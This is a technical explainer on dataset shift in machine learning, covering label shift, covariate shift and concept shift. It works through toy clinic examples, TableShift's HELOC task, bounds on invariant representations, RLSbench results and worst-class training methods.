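Without diagnosing anyone, a clinic can fill in only the row for the share flagged, which is the same in both accounts. If it wrongly assumes pure label shift, it will tell flagged patients that they have an 89% chance of illness when the true figure is 67%. If it wrongly assumes covariate shift, it will leave the figure at 67% when it should be 89%. If it assumes nothing, it can't use the flags to rule out any base rate in the target, from 0% to 100%.

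The first round of the expectation-maximisation method averages the unadjusted probabilities and gives 33%, the estimate under covariate shift. Only the later rounds, which adjust each probability to the new base rate, depend on the assumption of pure label shift.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer knows the exact source distribution of features and labels, and the exact target distribution of features. The developer can then work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible p(y|x) there.

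No method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. With a yes/no label, two different versions of p(y|x) may both fit the data. A classifier that answers "yes" wherever the first version gives a higher chance of a positive than the second does, and "no" elsewhere, is more accurate if the first version is true than if the second is. Nothing in the data shows which version is true, so the data can't determine the classifier's accuracy.

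Their example has a single numerical feature that follows a bell curve within each class. Suppose, for instance, that the feature is a blood test whose average is 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In the source, 20% of people are ill. In the target, the test results follow an even mixture of the two bell curves. Under pure label shift, 50% of the target is ill. Under covariate shift, about 35% is ill, because a given test result implies the same probability of illness as in the source. Both explanations fit the target's test results perfectly, so collecting more of them would not show which is correct.

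Garg and colleagues write that the label-shift and covariate-shift accounts give different error rates for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. In the toy population, pure label shift means 71 more missed patients per 1,000 than covariate shift, and 100 fewer false alarms. If the increase in missed patients equalled the decrease in false alarms, a classifier would have the same accuracy under both accounts, but a developer without labels could not know that the two were equal.

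The same paper presents a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy, then predicts that target accuracy will equal the share of target cases above the same threshold. On a range of image and language benchmarks, it estimated target accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. Garg and colleagues stress that it too must fail on some shifts. Its success suggests that the shifts in those benchmarks have something in common, which other shifts need not share.

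### What unlabelled data can rule out

Pure label shift can be tested using the features. If p(x|y) is fixed, the target's features must be a mixture of the source's positive and negative cases, and only the proportions can change. A single yes/no flag gives a weak test, because the flagged share only has to lie between the FPR and the TPR. In the toy population, any share from 10% to 80% passes.

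A more detailed feature gives a stronger test. Suppose the classifier scores each patient as high, medium or low, where "high" means the same as "flagged" did before.

| Score | Ill patients in the source | Healthy patients in the source | Target if pure label shift raised the base rate to 50% | Invented target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 17.5% | 35% |
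| Low | 5% | 70% | 37.5% | 20% |

Medium scores occur in 15% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so in any mixture of the two groups, between 15% and 20% of patients have medium scores. If 35% of patients in the target have medium scores, pure label shift cannot be the explanation, unless the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The confusion-matrix estimator also gives conflicting estimates. Counting only high scores as flags gives an estimated base rate of 50%. Counting medium scores as well raises the TPR to 95%, the FPR to 30% and the flagged share to 80%, and the estimate becomes (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 77%. Under pure label shift, every threshold should give the same estimate apart from chance. Large disagreements between thresholds therefore suggest that the shift is not pure label shift, and they are easy to check for.

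A target that passes the test may still have covariate shift, as the blood-test example shows. But the change in p(x) would have to make the target look like a mixture of the two classes, which is less likely to happen by accident when there are many features. Passing the test with many features is therefore some evidence for pure label shift, while passing it with one yes/no flag is almost none.

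Covariate shift, by contrast, allows p(x) to change in any way, so it is compatible with almost any set of unlabelled target cases, including the invented data in the table. It gives a base rate of 36% for that data. The only incompatible targets are those with feature values absent from the source. The source has no p(y|x) for those cases, and Garg and colleagues exclude them from their definition of covariate shift.

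Automatic shift detectors have the same limitation. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) compares tests that run on unlabelled data. Some compare the features of the two domains, and one, based on the work of Lipton and colleagues, compares a classifier's outputs and is meant to detect changes in the base rate. In the toy population, a rise in flags from 24% to 45% would set off that test whether the cause was label shift or covariate shift. The test shows that something changed, but attributing the change to the base rate requires already assuming label shift. The paper notes that detecting concept shift requires target labels.

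### What a few target labels add

In the toy case, a small number of labels can distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Flagged patients are the most useful to label, because 89% of them are ill under pure label shift and 67% under covariate shift. If doctors diagnose 30 flagged target patients, they should find about 27 ill under pure label shift and 20 under covariate shift. A reasonable rule is to conclude label shift if at least 24 are ill. By the binomial distribution, this rule is wrong 4% of the time if the truth is pure label shift and 8% of the time if it is covariate shift.

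The choice of which patients to diagnose affects how many labels are needed. The two accounts imply rates of 18% and 5% among unflagged patients, and 30 labels from that group would lead to the wrong conclusion up to about one time in five. A random sample of target patients would need about 67 people to include 30 with a flag.

This check can only choose between label shift and covariate shift. If 12 of the 30 flagged patients were ill, both would be implausible, and the doctors would have to conclude that the relation between flag and illness had changed in some other way. If 23 or 24 were ill, the shift might easily be a mix of the two, with some change in both p(x|y) and p(y|x).

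### Formal tests with labels from both domains

With plenty of labels from both domains, one can test each factor of the joint distribution separately. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents one such method, DetectShift, which measures and tests for changes in the distributions of labels and features and in the conditional relation between them. According to the paper, earlier methods detected only particular kinds of shift, could not test formally for them, or worked only on features with few dimensions or few values. The paper argues that knowing the kind of shift helps a user decide both whether and how to adapt a model.

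Label shift requires p(x|y) to stay the same across domains. A common way to test this is to train a classifier on only the positive cases from both domains to guess which domain each came from. If it does better than chance on new cases, the positives differ between the domains, and the shift is not pure label shift. One then repeats the test on the negatives. For covariate shift, one instead tests whether the domain helps to predict the label once the features are known.

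A drop in AUROC too large to be due to chance also rules out pure label shift, as does an accuracy gap larger than the change in base rate could produce. Both checks need only a model's results.

The result of any such test depends on the sample size. With few labelled positives, a test will often miss a real change in p(x|y), and the user may wrongly conclude that the shift is pure label shift. In a task like Public Health Insurance, with over 800,000 target test cases, the test would reject pure label shift because of differences too small to affect accuracy. The size of the change is more informative than the test result, which is a reason to use methods that report both.

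### Causal direction as a guide

Moreno-Torres and colleagues linked label shift to problems where the label causes the features, and covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label. This is because a causal process tends to stay the same when its inputs change. For example, p(x|y) is stable if a disease produces the same symptoms everywhere, and p(y|x) is stable if a bank applies the same lending rule everywhere.

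Tabular data rarely fit either case, because one table holds both causes and effects of the label. In TableShift's Diabetes task, the features include diet, smoking and exercise, which can contribute to diabetes, and stroke and heart disease, which can result from it. Others, such as household income, may be both causes and effects of ill health. A change in diet between domains would produce something like covariate shift, while p(x|y) for the features that result from diabetes might stay the same.

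*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) compares models restricted to features that cause the label with models that use every feature. The models with every feature offered better combinations of source and target accuracy. If causal relations stayed stable across domains, the restricted models should have held up better in new ones. According to the paper, this result doesn't contradict the theory, but the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in the tabular settings studied.

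Knowing the causal direction is a good reason to suspect one kind of shift, as in a disease outbreak, but it doesn't replace checking against labeled data.

### Shifts that are neither

Some shifts fit neither definition but still change only part of the distribution. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) defines sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few features change together, while the distribution of the other features, given the label and those few, stays the same. For example, a company builds a model to predict which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but within each state the customers who leave look the same as before.

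Suppose half of all patients in the toy population live in the north and half in the south, and 20% are ill in each region. In the target, 50% of northerners and 10% of southerners are ill, while the TPR and FPR stay at 80% and 10% in each region. The overall base rate rises from 20% to 30%. This isn't pure label shift, because the share of ill patients who live in the north rises from 50% to 83%, which changes p(x|y). It isn't covariate shift either, because the chance that a flagged patient is ill rises to 89% in the north and falls to 47% in the south. A correction based only on the overall base rate would put that chance at 77% in both regions.

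If the clinic knows that region is the feature that matters, it can run the confusion-matrix estimator in each region. The flagged shares there are 45% and 17%, which give the correct base rates of 50% and 10%. Chen and colleagues address the harder case where nobody knows which features shifted. Their method, SEES, reweights the source cases to match the target's features, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It then uses the weights to estimate the model's performance in the target, and reports the chosen features as the explanation of the shift.

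"Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift" studies cases where the label and a few features shift together. Label shift, in which only the label shifts, and covariate shift in a few features are both special cases. The paper proves that the shift can be uniquely identified from labeled training data and unlabeled new data when the unshifted features differ enough from class to class. That requires enough unshifted features, and the condition can fail if more than half of all features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, the paper's method, SEES, reduced the error in estimated model performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

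The wider family of shifts still requires the assumption that few features shifted. Chen and colleagues point out that if p(x) is identical in the two domains, a method that uses only features cannot detect any change in the labels. This happens in the invented concept-shift clinic, where the same people coughed but doctors counted more of them as ill.

### The home-equity credit task

FICO HELOC, TableShift's home-equity credit task, has the second-largest base-rate difference in the benchmark, at 31 points. Gardner and colleagues made its two domains by splitting the data at a value of 63 on one feature, an outside company's estimate of each borrower's risk.

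The split between the domains rules out pure label shift. All the borrowers in one domain have estimates above 63 and all those in the other have lower ones, so the estimates do not overlap, even among borrowers who repaid their loans.

If the estimate is one of the model's features, the split meets the definition of covariate shift, because the domain depends only on x and selecting cases by their features cannot change p(y|x). But this has little practical meaning here, because the training data contain no borrowers with the kind of estimate found in the target domain, and so provide no direct evidence of how those borrowers behave. If a developer removes the estimate from the features, p(y|x) will probably also differ between the domains, since borrowers who match on every other feature can have different estimates and different chances of repaying.

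The published accuracies would not show any of this. CatBoost scored 72.7% in the source and 58.2% in the target. A model with a TPR of 38.3% and a TNR of 84.5% in both domains would have the same accuracies, so the results are consistent with pure label shift, even though the task's design rules it out.

It is also unclear which side of the cut is the training domain. According to the appendix of the TableShift paper, models train on borrowers with estimates above 63, and a positive case is someone who fell 90 days behind. The paper's summary of tasks, however, gives loan repayment as the target. TableShift's documentation page, *Benchmark Datasets*, contains both descriptions.

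In FICO's data a higher estimate means a safer borrower, so the base rates of 25.5% in the source and 56.9% in the target allow two readings:

- The appendix is right on both points. Models train on safer borrowers, of whom 25.5% fell behind, and the target is riskier borrowers, of whom 56.9% did.
- The appendix is wrong on both points. Models train on riskier borrowers, of whom 25.5% repaid, and the target is safer borrowers, of whom 56.9% did.

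The sizes of the domains favour the second reading. The source has 2,776 borrowers and the target 7,683, so about 48.6% of all borrowers are positive, give or take 1.5 points. *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (Feurer, 2023) is a copy of the same data without the rows that hold no information, and its classes make up 52% and 48%. The positives are therefore probably the smaller class. Descriptions of the data usually give borrowers who fell behind as the larger class, so the positives would be those who repaid.

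*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) also supports this reading. It splits borrowers into low-risk and high-risk groups at 70 on the same estimate, which would be an odd threshold if only 27% of borrowers scored above 63, as the appendix implies. It also appears to call the group with lower estimates "low risk", so the name "risk estimate" may have misled more than one team. Confirming this would require the benchmark's code or the original file.

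The base-rate difference is the same on both readings, but the consequences for a lender differ. Most methods predicted "no" for every borrower in this task. On the appendix's reading, "no" means that the borrower would keep up with payments, so a lender who relied on these methods would have made many bad loans. On the other reading, "no" means that the borrower would not repay, so the lender would have turned everyone away, even though 57% of the target population were good customers.

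### A 2026 study of tabular foundation models

Later papers treat HELOC as an example of label shift, although Gardner and colleagues split the data by risk estimate. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine neural networks pretrained on large collections of tables. They used three TableShift tasks, including HELOC, and listed HELOC's shift variable as "Label distribution". *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists HELOC in the same way.

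Loza and colleagues measure the shift gap as the fall in AUROC from source to target. AUROC stays the same under pure label shift, so this gap doesn't measure how well a model handles a change in the base rate. Any real fall in AUROC on HELOC would be evidence that the shift is not purely label shift.

The falls may not be real, because some of the test sets are small. Gaps in the study range from 0.003 to 0.060. The HELOC source test set has 278 borrowers, about 71 of them positive, so its AUROC of about 0.72 has a standard error of nearly 0.04. Loza and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, but every seed used the same test borrowers, so the variation between seeds doesn't include this uncertainty. Childhood Lead has a similar problem, with only about 43 positives in its source test set.

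The size of the gap on each dataset does not suggest that label shift is the main cause either. The gap was largest on Childhood Lead, where base rates differ by 5 points, and smaller on HELOC, where they differ by 31. Loza and colleagues nevertheless conclude, as TableShift does, that label shift is the most relevant type of shift for these models.

They also single out Mitra as sensitive to label shift because it lost the most AUROC on HELOC. All the models were tested on the same borrowers, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of each gap. But Mitra's loss of AUROC means that it ranked borrowers in the target less well, which a change in the base rate alone cannot cause. To test a model for sensitivity to label shift, one can resample the source test set to a different base rate, which keeps p(x|y) fixed, and then measure accuracy and calibration.

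### TableShift's measures of covariate and concept shift

Gardner and colleagues measure covariate shift with Δ_x, which is the optimal transport dataset distance. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another with the least work, and here the piles are datasets. David Alvarez-Melis and Nicolò Fusi designed this distance to compare labelled datasets. The distance between two cases includes a term for how much the features of their classes differ, so Δ_x does not measure p(x) alone.

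For concept shift, they compare a source-trained network's activations, the numbers that one of its inner layers produces, on test cases from the two domains. They summarise each domain's activations by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and calculate the Fréchet distance between the two summaries:

Δ_y|x = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers use a similar distance to judge how closely generated images resemble real ones.

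The activations depend only on the features, so Δ_y|x would be zero at the concept-shift clinic, where only the definition of illness had changed. In the toy population, it would have the same positive value under pure label shift, which changes p(y|x), as under covariate shift, which doesn't. Δ_y|x is in effect a second measure of covariate shift, limited to the aspects of the features that the network uses.

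The correlation of 0.99 between Δ_x and Δ_y|x comes almost entirely from the very large values of the two intensive-care tasks. Without them, the correlation over the remaining 13 tasks is −0.13, because Unemployment has a very large Δ_y|x and a modest Δ_x. Rank correlation is less sensitive to extreme values, and it is 0.84 for all 15 tasks and 0.75 without the intensive-care tasks. The two measures therefore order the tasks in much the same way.

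The extreme values probably reflect the form of the data more than the size of the shift, because distances like these grow with the number of features and depend on their units. Each intensive-care task has over 1,000 features. If Δ_x measured only the size of the shift, the shift from one insurance group to another in the same hospital would be billions of times larger than any shift in income or region.

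Gardner and colleagues tentatively conclude from the correlation that covariate shift, not concept shift, may drive the losses of accuracy that label shift doesn't explain, though they say this needs further analysis. Neither measure can detect concept shift, so the data don't support one explanation over the other.

### Splitting the loss of accuracy into parts

A different approach starts from the loss of accuracy and divides it among the factors that changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, present a method of this kind called DISDE. It compares the domains on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to feature values common in both. Let a_S(x) and a_T(x) be the model's accuracy on cases with features x in the source and in the target. The shift gap is then the sum of three terms:

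- the average of a_S over the shared distribution minus its average over the source, which is a change in p(x);
- the average of a_T − a_S over the shared distribution, which is a change in p(y|x);
- the average of a_T over the target minus its average over the shared distribution, which is again a change in p(x) and includes cases that are rare or absent in the source.

The middle term compares cases with the same features in both domains. It requires labels from the target, and this extra data lets it avoid the impossibility result. Newer decompositions add confidence intervals and divide each term among individual features.

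This split and the earlier one by base rate can describe the same loss of accuracy in different ways. The table applies both to the toy population, in percentage points. The shared distribution weights each feature value by p_S(x)p_T(x)/(p_S(x) + p_T(x)), and the table combines the two terms for p(x) into one.

| | Target under pure label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shift gap | −3.0 | −5.9 |
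| Split by label: change in the base rate | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Split by label: change in TPR and TNR | 0 | −4.6 |
| Split by features: change in p(x) | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| Split by features: change in p(y\|x) | −1.4 | 0 |

Under pure label shift, the split by label assigns the whole loss to the base rate. The split by features has no term for the base rate and assigns nearly half the loss to a change in p(y|x). Both are correct, because a new base rate does change p(y|x). But a reader who sees only the split by features might think the symptoms of the illness had changed.

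This affects how to read the evidence on tabular data. Cai and colleagues apply DISDE to predicting employment from census records, where it can suggest ways to improve a model. WhyShift, the other tabular benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used, separated changes in p(x) from changes in p(y|x) and found that changes in p(y|x) were the more common cause of large losses. That seems to contradict TableShift, where concept shift had no clear relation to the gap and label shift did. Part of the contradiction comes from TableShift's inability to measure concept shift. The rest may be partly a difference in definitions, since some of the loss that TableShift attributes to the base rate would count as a change in p(y|x) in WhyShift.

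DISDE also needs feature values that occur in both domains. HELOC has none when the risk estimate is among the features, so the term for p(y|x) is undefined and DISDE attributes the whole loss to borrowers unlike any in the source. Splitting the same data differently, for example by the age of the credit file, would leave borrowers with similar risk estimates in both domains, and one could then check whether they repaid at the same rate.

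## What happens to robustness methods when base rates differ?

Many training methods designed for distribution shift rely on the base rate being the same in the source and target domains, and some do worse than ordinary training when it differs. How well a method handles a new base rate depends largely on whether unlabelled cases from the target are available.

### Features that look alike in every domain

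One popular approach is to learn features that have the same distribution in every domain, called invariant representations. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one network turns each case into a list of numbers, its features. A second network predicts the label from these features, and a third predicts which domain the case came from. Training adjusts the first network so that the second does well on labelled source cases and the third does badly. If the third network does no better than chance, the features look alike in both domains. Researchers hope that a classifier that works on the source features will then work on the target features too.

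A difference in base rates limits how well this can work. Suppose a classifier flags a share q of the cases in a domain with base rate π. It must get at least |q − π| of them wrong, because each mistake moves the flagged share away from the base rate by only one case. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier flags the same share q in each. Writing ε for the error rate, we get

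ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − π_S| + |q − π_T| ≥ |π_T − π_S| = |Δ|

The last step holds by the triangle inequality, since |π_S − q| + |q − π_T| is at least |π_S − π_T|. So for any classifier, the two error rates add up to at least the base-rate difference.

For Public Health Insurance, the TableShift task with the largest label shift, the limit is 0.41. A classifier with invariant features and CatBoost's source error of 18.6% would misclassify at least 22.6% of the target cases. CatBoost itself misclassifies 31.0%, so the limit still leaves room for improvement on this task.

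In the toy population, where the base rate rises from 20% to 50%, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 points if the features are invariant. The original classifier, with no adaptation, has error rates of 12% and 15%, a total of 27 points, so making the features invariant would guarantee a higher total.

Under pure label shift the damage is greater still. If p(z|y), the distribution of the learned features z within each class, is the same in both domains, then

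p_T(z) − p_S(z) = Δ × [p(z|positive) − p(z|negative)]

When the features are invariant, the left side is zero. Since Δ is not zero, the bracket must be zero, which means that positives and negatives have identical features. Making the domains look alike therefore requires discarding everything that distinguishes the ill from the healthy. In the toy population, the best remaining classifier would label everyone healthy, with error rates of 20% and 50% in the two domains.

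In practice, methods align the features only partly. If the shares of examples flagged in the two domains differ by d, the limit falls from |Δ| to |Δ| − d.

### The published theorem

The best-known version of this limit comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Their theorem is

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' label distributions, and d_Z is the Jensen–Shannon distance between their feature distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1.

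The theorem has three conditions. First, the label must be binary, and a fixed rule in each domain must determine it from the original features. Second, both domains must use the same classifier on the learned features. Third, d_Y must be at least as large as d_Z. A corollary allows each domain its own way of producing the features, so training a separate feature network for the target does not remove the limit.

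For Public Health Insurance, d_Y is 0.36, so the theorem gives a minimum total error of 0.065 when the features are perfectly invariant. The simple argument gives 0.41 and needs no assumption about how the labels arise. Under perfect alignment, the theorem's minimum is always at most half the simple argument's, because the squared Jensen–Shannon distance between two base rates never exceeds |Δ|.

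Zhao and colleagues give an example without label shift in which their bound is loose. In the source, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and a case is positive if x is above −½. In the target, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a case is positive if x is below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value makes the features invariant, because both domains then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. But the positives are now in the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target, so any rule that is right about a value in one domain is wrong about it in the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 1, although both base rates are 50% and the theorem's lower bound on the sum is 0. Invariant features can fail for reasons other than a difference in base rates.

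Zhao and colleagues also write that, when label distributions differ a lot, reducing the source error and aligning the features "will only increase the target error". Their theorem doesn't show this, because it only gives a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. That bound can rise without increasing the target error if the sum is already far enough above it.

They trained DANN to recognise handwritten and photographed digits, transferring between three datasets with different mixes of digits. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline could mean that alignment became harmful as it became more complete, but it could also come from differences in how the digits look across the datasets.

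*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn invariant features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. It proposes aligning the features within each class instead. Versions of DANN based on this idea estimate the ratio of target to source base rate for each class during training, and weight the source cases by it. The weighted source then has the same mix of labels as the target, so matching their features no longer requires the classifier to flag the wrong number of cases.

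TableShift also includes DANN, but in a form that uses no target data and only aligns the training domains with each other. Gardner and colleagues ran it on nine tasks, and on five of them (Diabetes, Food Stamps, Unemployment, Hospital Readmission and ICU Hospital Mortality) it scored exactly the same as a majority-class classifier. A classifier that gives every case the same answer is perfectly invariant, so DANN can satisfy its training objective this way. The training objective may not be the cause here, because VREx, which evens out the loss across training domains without aligning features, also had majority-class scores on three of the same tasks.

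### RLSbench

The theory concerns only methods that align features. To find out whether other methods also fail, *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 domain adaptation methods that use unlabelled target data. The study trained more than 30,000 models on 14 datasets (11 image, two tabular and one text).

The datasets supplied 56 pairs of source and target domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, or hospital records from different years. Base rates differed little within each pair, so the researchers created label shift by resampling only the target. They drew new class proportions at random at four levels of severity, and kept the original proportions as a fifth setting. With two random draws per setting, this gave 560 pairs. They call this combination of shifts "relaxed label shift", because p(y) can change by any amount while p(x|y) changes modestly.

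The simulated shifts are large compared with most of those in TableShift. For a yes/no label that starts evenly split, the published formula gives the new base rate a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at the mildest level and 41 at the most severe. In TableShift, ten of the 15 base-rate differences are under 8 points.

With little or no label shift, the adaptation methods often beat source-only training, which uses labelled source data and no target data. Under the most severe shift, every method except Noisy Student did worse than source-only training on the image datasets. On the tabular data, every method got worse under severe shifts, and many fell below source-only training. On the text data, DANN also fell below it, while some other methods held up better.

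Methods that don't explicitly align features can also fail when base rates differ. In self-training, a model labels the target cases with its own predictions and then trains on them. If positives were rarer in the domain where it first learned than in the target, it will label too few target cases positive and then train on those errors. Batch-norm adaptation rescales the numbers inside the network so that their averages on the target match a standard value. Those averages should change when the mix of classes changes, so the rescaling removes part of the signal, much as alignment does.

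Garg and colleagues tested a fix that works with almost any of these methods. It has two steps:

1. Resampling. Before training, balance the classes in the source data. In each round of training, label the target cases with the current model and resample them so that the predicted classes are also balanced.
2. Reweighting. After training, estimate the target base rate with one of the standard estimators, usually RLLS, and multiply each predicted probability by the estimated share of its class.

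Resampling keeps the base rates from interfering with training, and reweighting restores the correct ones afterward. Under large label shifts, combining the two often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. With no label shift, it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

The gains averaged over all severity levels are smaller. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the fix. For plain source training, the fix is reweighting alone. CDANN is a version of DANN whose domain-predicting network also takes the predicted label as input. The self-training method is FixMatch for images and the simpler PseudoLabel for text and tabular data.

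| Method | Income (tabular) | Hospital readmission (tabular) | Toxic comments (text) | Average of 11 image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain source training | 77.4 → 80.0 | 57.6 → 59.0 | 86.8 → 89.1 | 68.9 → 69.0 |
| DANN | 77.2 → 79.4 | 56.4 → 59.2 | 86.6 → 88.8 | 70.9 → 71.8 |
| CDANN | 78.1 → 80.4 | 56.7 → 59.9 | 86.9 → 88.9 | 71.4 → 72.3 |
| Self-training | 78.3 → 80.8 | 57.4 → 57.9 | 87.4 → 88.6 | 73.4 → 74.1 |

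On the tabular and text data, reweighting an ordinary model does nearly as well as anything else in the table, and on the comments it is best or second best. The more complicated training adds at most 0.9 points. On images, however, self-training and feature alignment help even before the fix, probably because the main problem there is the change in appearance between domains. Averaged over all levels of label shift, DANN is two points better than plain source training on images, so "fundamentally flawed" is too harsh for the partial alignment it achieves in practice.

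The fix can also reduce accuracy. On a dataset of satellite images, it lowered DANN's accuracy from 60.1% to 54.5%, while plain source training scored 69.0%. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings, reweighting lowered the accuracy of plain source training by 2.3 points, probably because p(x|y) changes too much between these domains for a reliable estimate of the base rate.

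The methods designed to handle label shift did not do better. Under severe shifts, the weighted versions of DANN and CDANN were often less accurate than plain source training, as was SENTRY, a self-training method that balances its predicted classes. Averaged over the image datasets, weighting changed DANN's accuracy from 70.9% to 70.8%, whereas the fix on its own improved accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on when training stops. A developer with no target labels has to choose that point by source accuracy, as Garg and colleagues did. When they used target labels instead, accuracy rose by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. The 8-point gain is larger than the differences between methods in the table, so a comparison in which only some methods used target labels to choose when to stop would be weak evidence about which method is better.

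### Training for the worst class

A developer with no target data can't estimate the new base rate, but can prepare for any base rate by training a model to do equally well on both classes. The gap formula, Δ × (TPR − TNR), is zero for such a model under pure label shift. One method gives more weight during training to whichever class currently has the higher loss. Another searches for the mix of classes on which the model would do worst and trains on that.

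This protection reduces accuracy at some base rates. In the earlier blood test example, results average 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people, and 20% of people in the source data are ill. Ordinary training produces a rule that flags anyone above 1.7, while worst-class training produces one that flags anyone above 1.0. The table gives the accuracy of both rules under pure label shift, and of a third rule whose threshold is set for the true base rate.

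| | Source (20% ill) | Target with 50% ill | Target with 5% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 78.8% | 93.8% |
| Worst-class training | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Threshold set for the true base rate | 88.8% | 84.1% | 96.0% |

Worst-class training scores 4.7 points lower than ordinary training in the source and 5.3 points higher if half the target population is ill. But if the illness becomes rarer, it scores almost 10 points lower. Only the method in the last row is best in every case, and it requires knowing the target base rate.

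Gardner and colleagues tested both methods in TableShift, on a standard neural network. On Public Health Insurance, training for the worst class gave an accuracy of 77.6% in the source and 36.4% in the target. A classifier that always predicts no public coverage would get the same scores, since 22.4% of source cases and 63.6% of target cases are positive. Such a classifier gets every positive case wrong, which is the opposite of the method's aim. CatBoost scored 81.4% in the source and 69.0% in the target.

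This may be because the benchmark selects each method's settings by source accuracy. A model that handled both classes equally well might have had an accuracy of 75% in both domains. It would have beaten CatBoost in the target, but a majority-class classifier with 77.6% accuracy in the source would have been selected instead. Selection by source accuracy thus favours the models most exposed to a change in the base rate.

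Across the benchmark's 15 tasks, worst-class training matched the majority-class scores on five. Compared with the same neural network under ordinary training, its target accuracy was higher on three tasks, equal on two and lower on ten, though some of those ten differences are too small to matter. The method that searches for the worst mix of classes did little better, matching the majority-class scores on five of 13 tasks. It was too slow to run on the two largest training sets, ASSISTments and Public Health Insurance.

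On the Income task, where the base rate rises from 32.1% to 39.8%, worst-class training nearly closed the gap between source and target accuracy. The network's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.3% under ordinary training, but only from 81.9% to 81.8% under worst-class training, a gain of half a point in target accuracy.

Food Stamps shows a problem with judging these methods by accuracy. Worst-class training scored 77.1% in the source and 75.2% in the target, below the 80.9% and 78.0% from answering "no" for everyone. The model must have answered "yes" for some people, and it probably found many food stamp recipients, but with more false alarms. Balanced accuracy would reflect that benefit, but the benchmark doesn't report it. Gardner and colleagues conclude that label-robust methods didn't remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy in both domains. That describes the results fairly, but the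 metric and the rule for choosing settings both put the methods at a disadvantage.

### A bound with a separate term for base rates

Most research on domain generalisation assumes that only p(x|y) changes. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, drop that assumption. They prove that a model's average loss in an unseen domain is at most the sum of three terms, which for a yes/no label are:

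- its average loss in the training domains;
- a label-prior term, |Δ| × (L₁ + L₀), where L₁ and L₀ are its average losses on positive and negative training cases;
- a feature term, which grows with the distance between each class's learned features in the new domain and the same class's features in the training domains.

The label-prior term is small if the model does well on both classes, however much the base rate changes. It is also a pessimistic bound, because it multiplies Δ by the sum of the two losses, while the exact increase in loss under pure label shift is Δ × (L₁ − L₀). In the toy population, with error rates as the losses, the term is 0.30 × (20% + 10%) = 9 points, but the error rate rises by only 3 points.

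The feature term compares ill people only with ill people, and healthy people only with healthy people. A method can therefore reduce it without making the classifier flag the same share of cases in every domain, so the limit of |Δ| on invariant features does not apply.

Yeom and colleagues base a training method, RC-Align, on the bound. It treats one training domain as a pretend target and takes a trial training step on the others, using the ordinary classification loss and an alignment loss that pulls each case's features towards the average for the same class in other domains. It then adjusts the original model so that it does well on the pretend target after such a step. RC-Align uses no target data and never estimates a base rate. Only the ordinary loss, which every method already minimises, deals with the label-prior term.

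The theoretical case for the alignment loss is weak. A second theorem bounds the distance in the feature term by the sum of the alignment loss, a measure of how spread out the features are, and the diameter of the feature space. But no two distributions in a space can be further apart than its diameter, so the inequality holds whatever the alignment loss is and can't show that reducing the loss helps. The experimental evidence is better. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, the alignment loss and the gap between target and source error had a correlation of 0.69 during training.

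RC-Align averaged 73.0% accuracy on four standard image benchmarks where the test domain is absent from training, compared with 72.6% for the best earlier method and 68.9% for ordinary training. It ranked first on two of the four benchmarks.

Yeom and colleagues also used five benchmarks in which some classes are rare and the class mix varies between domains. RC-Align had the highest average accuracy on all five, beating the best earlier method by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But these results may not measure accuracy on unseen domains. Ordinary training scored 75.3% on the long-tailed version of TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, and 46.1% on the standard version. The long-tailed version should be harder, so its higher score probably means that its training data include labelled cases from the test domains, although the paper describes a protocol that holds them out.

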